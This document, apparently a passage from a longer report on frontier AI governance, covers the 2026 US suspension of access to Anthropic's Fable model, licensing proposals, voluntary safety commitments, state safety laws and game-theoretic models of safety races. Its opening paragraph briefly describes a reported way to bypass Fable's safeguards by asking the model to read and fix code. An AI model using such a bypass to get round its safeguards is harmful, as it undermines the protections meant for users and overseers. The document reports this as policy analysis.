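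The reasons for the order were also in dispute. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about a security flaw that an Amazon researcher had found. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the flaw as a narrow way to bypass Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix the faults. It says the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The letter gave no details of the government's concern.

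Anthropic had an interest in making the flaw sound minor. But it also said that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, so the state had already seen the model when officials ordered the suspension. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that the government had lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing the licence requirement. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

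The episode shows that the executive can act as a licensing authority without a licensing law, at least against a company that keeps its models on servers and has foreign customers and staff. In some ways this worked better than a statute might have. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable the same night, after a letter late on a Friday afternoon, and that speed would have been invaluable if the model had really been about to cause a disaster.

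But Anthropic had no published standard to meet beforehand and no hearing before the order took effect. Judicial review would also have been difficult, because the 2018 Act exempts these decisions from the ordinary law on challenging agencies. The order applied only to Anthropic, although the company claimed that rival models had the same ability. Anthropic said it supports a government power to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The order's flaws are a strong argument for a licensing statute, even for people who distrust the state, because without one the government may use the same power with no published standard or prior hearing.

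### Would the regulator know enough, and for whom would it work?

A regulator can have a veto and still depend on the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration had to certify Boeing's 737 MAX before airlines could fly it, but it delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. The agency didn't fully understand a control system that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The certificate may have done harm by reassuring airlines and pilots.

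AI makes this harder because there is no agreed test of whether a model is safe. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, thinks it sensible in principle to evaluate internal models before they help to develop their successors, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. Supporters of licensing can reply that AI companies already make this decision, using the same poor tests and with a financial interest in the answer. Governments can also acquire some expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute took part in testing Fable's safeguards, and SAFE's resident evaluators would see far more than a regulator who only reads applications. These replies justify giving the regulator money and access, and treating its approval as weak evidence of safety.

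Regulators who know the industry well can also be too sympathetic to it. Regulatory capture happens when an agency serves the companies it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues applied this worry to AI licensing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023). If an application costs $20 million, it takes 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. Incumbents can also supply the technical staff who write the standards, and these staff may base them on the incumbents' own methods.

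This objection is weaker if the threshold is high, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford the application, and everyone else is exempt. But a high threshold doesn't help a company that is about to cross it, which would have to delay its first frontier model while established rivals sold theirs. People who want very few developers might welcome that effect, but those who fear concentrated power should count it as a serious drawback.

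Developers choosing among private verifiers would have a reason to avoid strict ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and inflated ratings contributed to the crisis. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the FRONTIER Act, expects verifiers to compete on quality, because developers would avoid slow or incompetent ones and the government could revoke the licences of biased ones.

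There is good evidence that changing how auditors are hired and checked can make their reports more truthful. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. Pollution is much easier to measure than the safety of a model, but an AI regulator could assign and pay verifiers in the same way.

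### Could a government abuse the power to refuse?

An official who can withhold a permit can ask for favours that have nothing to do with safety. In September 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses television stations, warned broadcasters about remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. ABC suspended Kimmel's show within hours, without the commission having to revoke any licence, and brought it back six days later. A president who controlled AI licences could press developers in the same way to change their models' political answers or to drop restrictions on surveillance.

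The June order came while Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon. The two may have been unrelated, but outsiders can't find out because the letter was secret. A good statute would limit refusals to a short list of dangers, require written reasons and let a court review refusals quickly. Such rules make abuse easier to see and harder to carry out, but they can't prevent it if the authority's head does whatever the president wants. The July text of FRONTIER let the Commerce Secretary appoint the under secretary who would run the system.

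A licensing law doesn't automatically remove the older powers. Unless Congress also restricts the export-control letters, the executive could refuse a licence under one law and ban foreign access under the other. Under the SAFE proposal, the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. Until then, the government would have a clearer right to stop models than it had in June, without most of the system meant to guide how it uses that right.

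### Does free-speech law allow it?

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before someone speaks, known as prior restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for licensing films. It held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove that the law doesn't protect the film. An AI licence that puts the burden of proof on the developer would fail this test if courts treated a model like a film.

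It is uncertain whether US courts would let the government require a licence to publish an AI model. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that this requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because programmers use source code to communicate ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they did. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld a ban on publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

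A licence for frontier models would be safer from a free-speech challenge under the second approach, because nobody reads trillions of weights to learn an idea, and a rule about help with biological weapons concerns what the model can do. The law would be much more vulnerable if it let officials refuse a licence because of the opinions a model expresses. The risk also depends on which activity needs a permit. A permit for training looks like a rule about industrial conduct, while a permit for publishing weights is closest to the Bernstein case. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

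No court has ruled on a federal licence for frontier models, because Congress hasn't created one. A prudent law would define the dangers by function, set short deadlines for the licensing authority and provide prompt review by a judge. Even a valid law would not permit retaliation. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and the same reasoning would apply to an official who refused a licence for that reason.

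### Foreign developers and old thresholds

A company couldn't avoid a sales licence by moving abroad. A Swiss drug company needs FDA approval to sell in the United States, and a foreign AI developer could likewise need a permit. A training licence is easier to avoid, since a company could train in another country and apply for a sales licence only when it wanted American customers. A developer that stays also has less reason to cut corners if its domestic rivals must meet the same conditions.

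A national licence gives good control over domestic developers and large commercial users, but very little over foreign open-weight models. R Street argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as chip shipments that inspectors can track by serial number. The June order is a partial counterexample, because Anthropic's control over access to its models served as a chokepoint. But an American licensing authority can't switch off a Chinese model that people have downloaded. It could forbid cloud companies and large businesses from using the model, though criminals and foreign governments could still use it.

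As training becomes more efficient, developers can build more capable models without reaching a licensing threshold based on computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 23 in three years. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train at the start would then take about 4.4 × 10²⁴, far below a threshold of 10²⁶. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which further reduces the computing power its training needs.

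Congress could let the regulator lower the threshold, but then more and more companies would need permits for abilities that had become common. Abilities would be a better trigger, though a developer can't measure them before training the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggest regulating companies according to features such as their spending on AI research. This would cover a large developer whatever method it used, but could miss a small one that unexpectedly built something dangerous. A law could combine a size test with a duty to report dangerous abilities at any scale. Every such definition takes continuing work. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

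### Decision rights under a licence

The answers depend on where the gate is:

| Decision | Licence for release only | Licence from training onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start training | The company | The company, if the authority agrees |
| Inspect | The company, the authority and approved testers | The same parties, from the planning stage |
| Release | The company, if the authority agrees | The company, if the authority agrees |
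| Set conditions of use | The authority sets a minimum and the company may add to it | The same |
| Modify | The company, with permission for major changes | The same, with permission also for major retraining |
| Withdraw | The company or the authority, for copies on servers the company controls | The same |
| Take the profit | The shareholders, after fees and penalties | The same |

A licence gives the authority a veto but not the power to make a company build or release anything. The wording of the licence determines whether the authority or the company settles cases that the rules don't cover. Courts can overrule either of them, though usually much later.

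Congress can amend the licensing system by changing the statute, and the regulator can amend it where Congress has let it write the thresholds and standards. All three December proposals would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June letter to Anthropic.

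## Assessing voluntary safety agreements

A voluntary agreement is much quicker to arrange than a licensing law. In July 2023, two months after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, seven companies made safety commitments to the White House. Nine more had joined by July 2024, and Congress still hasn't created the agency. The commitments were easy to agree on because they needed no vote and no company had to accept a term it disliked. That also makes it hard to tell how much signing them changes what a company does.

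### How to read a promise

Anyone judging such a promise can start with six questions:

- Whom does it bind?
- What exactly have they promised to do?
- What triggers the duty?
- Who checks?
- What follows a breach?
- Who may change the text?

The table below gives the answers for two clauses. One is the third commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), on protecting unreleased weights. The other is the end of clause IV of the commitments developers made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

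| Question | White House: protect the weights | Seoul: stop if the risk is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | 16 companies | 20 organisations, including four that joined later |
| Promised act | Invest in security, limit access to staff who need it, run a programme to detect insider threats | Don't develop or deploy the model at all |
| Trigger | An unreleased model more powerful than the current frontier | The developer can't keep the risk below its own thresholds |
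| Who checks? | Nobody named | The developer, with outsiders if it chooses |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |
| Who may change the text? | Not specified; the companies meant it to last until regulations cover the same issues | Each developer may change its approach if it publishes its reasons |

The commitments in the White House clause are fairly modest, and a company could satisfy the word "invest" by spending almost any amount. The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful overall than any yet released, so a company with a very capable but second-best model had no obligations under the clause as written. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

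The Seoul clause is far more demanding, since it commits developers "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases. But the developer sets the threshold, with government input only "as appropriate", and then tests the model and judges the result itself. If the threshold is "significant help" with a biological weapon, and tests show that the model helps novices with some steps but not others, the developer can decide that this help isn't significant and release the model without breaking its commitment.

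The Seoul signatories also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Outsiders can check whether each company published one by then, but they can hardly check whether any company has honoured the promise to stop.

### What the signatories have published

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of these commitments. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on them, using evidence from documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (about 76%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

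The average score was 52% in the published version, which is the figure to use. Another version gives 53%, although the company scores it lists average 52.5%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. On the security of model weights the average was just 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The other version also gives 22.9% in one place. That can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five got full marks, because the highest possible average would then be 20.8%.)

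These scores measure public disclosure, not conduct. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets zero, though it may have good reason to stay silent, since a detailed account of its defences would help a thief. A company can also get a point for describing a safeguard that doesn't work. Several of the 11 companies hardly develop models. When the first companies signed, Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

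The scores are roughly what one would expect if companies mostly did what suited them anyway. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for giving the government non-public information. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies that don't make such models got the points automatically. The average among the eight that do was 84%. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the companies with similar ones that hadn't signed, so they couldn't tell how much the commitments changed what companies did.

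The Seoul deadline is better evidence that a promise can change behaviour. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, and over half of these announcements came in 2025, the year of the deadline. Before Seoul, only a few developers had one.

But many signatories missed the deadline by months. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 published frameworks and six signatories without one. Of the other two signatories, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) gave the same count in June 2026 in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, with 8 of the 20 signatories still not meeting the commitment. A month later, in its *AI Safety Index*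 (2026), the Future of Life Institute was still urging two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), to publish a framework.

A published framework may also commit the company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores were to be expected because those industries have had decades of practice, but a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%. The median company could therefore have promised much more using only commitments that other companies had already made. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and they often left it unclear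 who makes the final decision.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) credits xAI with substantially implementing its framework, based on the company's own survey answers. Eight months later, the institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision. These findings could both be correct, because a company can carry out nearly everything in its framework if the framework requires little.

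Developers were also slow to give government testers the access they had promised. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the UK's institute that access by late April 2024. Access has improved a lot since then, as the UK institute's work on Fable 5 shows, but nobody could have forced the three companies to provide it sooner.

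### The federal review of 2026

President Trump created a more elaborate voluntary scheme in the United States on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The Commerce Department already had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the new scheme, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the model counts, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. Selected "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it next so that they can strengthen their defences before the public release.

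The 30-day period was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Participation is optional, but the order creates a permanent system for examining models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the Trump administration's first direct involvement in such testing.

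Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline and went through it with leading companies three days later, but did not publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from leaks. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework covers only closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, and it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

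That last rule could reduce the danger from internal use, but probably not by much, because officials asked for models as close to public release as possible. By then, a company's staff may have been using the model for months.

Excluding open models is odd for security reasons, since nobody can withdraw them after release. It may also hurt developers of open models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models the government seems to have approved. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports that officials told companies at the August meeting that they might add open models later.

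The main development since August has been a dispute over secrecy. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government said it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the two sides had reached an agreement about the request in September.

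Some secrecy is easy to defend, because a company that knew the exact test could train its model to pass, and a list of dangerous abilities might help attackers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the test but sees none for hiding how the programme works. He is right, because voluntary promises depend heavily on reputation. If people can't find out whether a company took part, what it agreed to or what the testers found, they can't think less of a company that refused. Secrecy also favours the companies that officials include. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

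The scheme is probably not voluntary in any ordinary sense. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials approved access case by case. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who calls this a system of soft compliance because a company can't really refuse once the White House sees a security risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls it a "de facto licensing regime".

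Even if every major developer takes part, that won't prove that voluntary agreements work. The developers may be taking part only because of what happened in June. The arrangement gives officials some of the power of a licensing authority without the safeguards that a statute could provide.

### Do promises lead to laws?

Supporters of voluntary agreements often present them as a first stage. The White House did so in 2023, when it called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Three states have since passed laws that look a lot like the promises that came before them:

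| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

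Safety frameworks link the voluntary agreements to the laws that followed. Anthropic published the first as company policy in September 2023, the Seoul signatories promised in 2024 to write their own, and California required them in 2025. By then legislators had a dozen examples to work from, and companies could hardly claim that writing one was impossible. Illinois went further with a law requiring an audit, which the Seoul text had left to each developer. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so.

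The order of events doesn't prove that the promises caused the laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the later state bills, which put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability, partly to the controversy over California's failed SB 1047. Governments have also legislated without waiting for promises. China has required registration and security assessments for many public AI services since August 2023, while Zhang and colleagues date the main voluntary commitments there to December 2024, when 17 companies signed.

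Basing a law on companies' own documents also has drawbacks. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised only to "consider" a pause can comply without pausing. The law may even encourage vague promises, since breaking a precise one is now easier to punish. Developers may also amend their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The fine is also small. The laws in California and New York apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is less than a day's revenue for any of them.

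These laws change some of the answers to the six questions. The state now decides who is bound, an attorney general can sue over a breach, and a developer can't withdraw from the duty to have a framework. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, many developers will probably follow the strictest common standard everywhere, so three states may set a national rule. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, has argued for passing similar laws in several states, which Congress could then replace with a single federal standard based on them. Anthropic opposes replacing the state laws with anything weaker.

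In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that US brokers pay for and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. According to the Observer, developers would at first submit frontier models for review voluntarily. Once the process had proved effective, passing the review would become a condition of entering the market. Hassabis said the improvised suspension of Fable and Mythos had convinced him that Washington needed a permanent structure.

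Starting voluntarily would let reviewers find out which tests are useful before failing one had legal consequences. But FINRA membership is compulsory under federal law for most brokers who deal with the public, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The proposal therefore depends on moving from the voluntary stage to a compulsory one, and someone has to decide when the process has proved itself. If the industry decides, the compulsory stage may never start. A statute could instead start it automatically after, say, two years unless Congress voted to stop it.

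### Do promises delay laws?

Critics think that voluntary promises can make legislation less likely, because a signing ceremony makes a problem look as though someone is dealing with it and legislators turn to other things. Companies may make promises for that reason. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett model firms that cut pollution just enough to persuade voters that fighting for a law isn't worth the trouble. Their data on American states fit the model, since toxic emissions fell faster where environmental groups had more members and a new law was presumably a greater threat.

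This isn't always bad for the public, which may get much of the benefit without a political fight. But the benefit depends on the threat, and if the threat goes away, there is no longer a reason to keep the promise.

The evidence that voluntary commitments have delayed AI legislation is weak. The United States has had such commitments for more than three years and still has no federal statute on frontier models, but Congress is slow about many things, and nobody can know what it would have done without the commitments. The rush of federal bills in 2026 followed the Hugging Face break-in, although a voluntary review was already under way, so at least in that case the break-in mattered more than any voluntary commitment. The commitments' influence on the content of laws is easier to see, because when legislators did act, they mostly required companies to publish and follow their own rules.

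### Nuclear power and chemicals

Two older industries also began to regulate themselves after disasters, with very different results. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. Its inspectors spend weeks at each plant, usually about every two years, and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives see how their plants compare with others, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

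American reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. Over the same period, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year to fewer than one. These improvements weren't all due to INPO, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident, and utilities learned from experience.

INPO also had the backing of the NRC, which could shut plants down. Joseph Rees describes an example in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect, as the utility had less reason to listen while its reactors were running. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's directors that its senior management was to blame, and the chairman and the president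 soon left. INPO and the NRC together still missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining.

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, followed the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. The main American trade association launched it in 1988 and made participation a condition of membership. For more than a decade the programme had no independent inspections, and the association did not expel any member for failing to comply.

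Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996 (*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000). Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied more than 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme (*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, 2013). Some companies may have joined mainly to improve their reputation.

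The same two economists estimated in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about 69%. A likely explanation for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms other people.

If the same holds for AI, companies will probably be better at keeping promises to protect their weights from thieves than promises to give up a profitable model because it endangers strangers. Most AI agreements look more like early Responsible Care than INPO, because signatories face no penalties or regular inspections. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are a step towards INPO's method, but so far no regulator with the power to halt a company's operations backs them. Utilities in the 1980s also mostly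 had local monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without helping competitors take their customers.

Researchers could test Responsible Care only because a 1986 federal law made plants report their toxic emissions. Wang and colleagues had no equivalent data for AI and had to rely on what companies chose to publish. Compulsory incident reports in California and New York may eventually provide some of the missing data, if the states release enough of what they receive. A limited legal reporting requirement would therefore make even a voluntary agreement easier to judge.

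### Decision rights under a voluntary agreement

| Decision | Who makes it | What the promise adds |
|---|---|---|
| Start training | The company | It may have promised to stop above a threshold it sets itself |
| Inspect | The company, and outsiders it invites | Up to 30 days' access for the US government, if the company submits a closed model |
| Release | The company | Possibly a delay; no formal veto for anyone outside |
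| Set conditions of use | The company | The government helps to choose the trusted partners who get early access |
| Modify | The company | Usually nothing beyond a promise to test major new versions |
| Withdraw | The company, for copies on servers it controls | Usually nothing |
| Take the profit | The shareholders | Nothing |

On paper, voluntary safety agreements differ little from closed corporate development. The company also decides what to do in cases its promise doesn't cover, and it usually decides whether the promise covers a given case.

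The power to amend is just as one-sided. A developer can rewrite its own safety framework, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's since 2023. No single signatory can change the Seoul text, but each can change how it meets the commitments if it explains why. The American review is an exception because the executive branch wrote the framework and can revise it. Companies outside the meetings may not learn of changes.

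## Testing promises against competitive pressure

Developers can rewrite their own safety promises, so a promise is only as strong as their reasons for keeping it. The main reason to break one is competitive pressure, meaning the money, influence or lead that a developer expects to lose by being more careful than its rivals. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps work out how strong the reasons for keeping a promise must be to outweigh that pressure.

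### When cutting corners always pays

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each about to train a new model, and each can keep its safeguards or cut them to save time. The table gives their profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B keeps its safeguards | B cuts them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguards | 100, 100 | 20, 140 |
| A cuts them | 140, 20 | 60, 60 |

If B keeps its safeguards, A earns 40 more by cutting its own. If B cuts its safeguards, A still earns 40 more by cutting, 60 instead of 20. B is in the same position, so both cut and earn 60, although each would have earned 100 if both had kept their safeguards. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The figures leave out any harm to other people, which may well be the largest loss.

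A promise to keep the safeguards makes no difference here unless the expected penalty for breaking it is large enough. If p is the chance that someone detects a breach and F is the penalty, the expected penalty is p × F, and the promise holds only if this is greater than 40. The penalty must therefore be above 80 if half of breaches are detected, and above 400 if only one in ten is. Even with certain detection, the maximum fine of $1 million under California's SB 53 would deter only breaches worth less than that. Losing customers, staff and political goodwill can add to the penalty, but only if the breach is detected.

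Companies that compete for years can also punish each other for cutting safeguards. Suppose both stay careful until one cuts its safeguards, and then both cut them in every later round. Compared with staying careful, the first company to cut gains 40 once and loses 40 in each later round. It has no expected net gain from cutting if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. If the rival takes one extra round to notice, that chance has to be at least 71%. A developer that expects the next generation of models to settle the race therefore has little reason to worry about being punished later.

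### When each would rather be careful

Now suppose that a company that cuts its safeguards while the other keeps them earns 90 instead of 140, perhaps because an accident could ruin it. A then prefers to keep its safeguards if B does, since 100 is better than 90, but still prefers to cut them if B cuts its own. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a trust dilemma.

In this game, each developer will be careful without the threat of a penalty if it is confident enough that the other will be too. If A thinks B will be careful with probability q, it expects 100q + 20(1 − q) from caution and 90q + 60(1 − q) from cutting corners, so caution is better if q is above 80%. An inspector who raised A's confidence from 70% to 90% would lead A to switch to caution, even without the power to punish. The same inspector would not change A's decision in the prisoner's dilemma, because A would cut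 its safeguards even if it were certain that B was careful.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because it would greatly raise the risk of war and of losing control of the AI. If so, cooperation is in both sides' interest. But a government that thinks the risk of losing control is tiny will see the race as a prisoner's dilemma instead, so verification alone won't persuade it to slow down.

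Companies can also gain from being careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. If visible caution brought each developer a benefit of more than 40 through staff and customers, each would do better to keep its safeguards whatever its rival did. But recruits can only reward practices they know about, and the gain from cutting corners may be far larger than anything they can offer.

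Amodei admits the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that this encourages its rivals to do both. He doesn't consider this a good trade, because he also thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

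### More teams and more information

The best-known formal model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, and a disaster follows with probability 1 − s, using the winner's s. When μ is large, capability matters more than reducing safety in determining which team wins.

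A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team in equilibrium chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), capped at 1. Adding a team therefore makes every team less careful, unless μ/(ne) is still at least 1 with the larger n, in which case they all keep choosing full safety.

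If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly its expected payoff from overtaking. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the second team, where e is the enmity between teams. The second team does better by overtaking if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader keeps its safety at Δ/e. If Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5, s is 0.4 and the chance of a disaster is 60%. If Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can be completely safe without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

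With μ = 1, these formulas give the following average chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In this table, more teams and more information both increase the danger. But when each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger if skill matters much more than corner-cutting, because the winner among many teams is probably skilled enough to be careful.

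The model has a single race with a single prize, and the teams can't make agreements. Real companies share a market and release new AI systems every few months, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The result about information is still a useful warning for designing transparency rules. Publishing what each company's systems can do shows rivals how close they are, which increases the danger in the model. Publishing evidence of their safeguards could provide the confidence that an assurance game requires. Many disclosure rules cover both kinds of information.

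### Agreements with sanctions

In *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-regulation in AI Development* (2022), The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues added voluntary safety agreements to a model of an AI development race. In the model, careful developers spend resources on safety and move at normal speed. Reckless developers move faster but may suffer a disaster and lose everything they have gained. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best.

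Suppose reckless developers are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, and the prize is so large that the cost of safety hardly matters. If the risk of disaster is below 33%, developers as a group earn more when they are all reckless. If it is above 78%, careful behaviour spreads on its own. Between those figures, they would do better if they were all careful, but reckless behaviour spreads. A penalty on all reckless developers would help in this middle range, but below 33% it would slow progress that benefits the group.

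Han and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to sign a safety agreement, and punishing only those who sign and then break it. In a short race, they found that this worked well at every level of risk they considered. The agreement reduces recklessness where caution is worthwhile and leaves developers free to hurry where it isn't.

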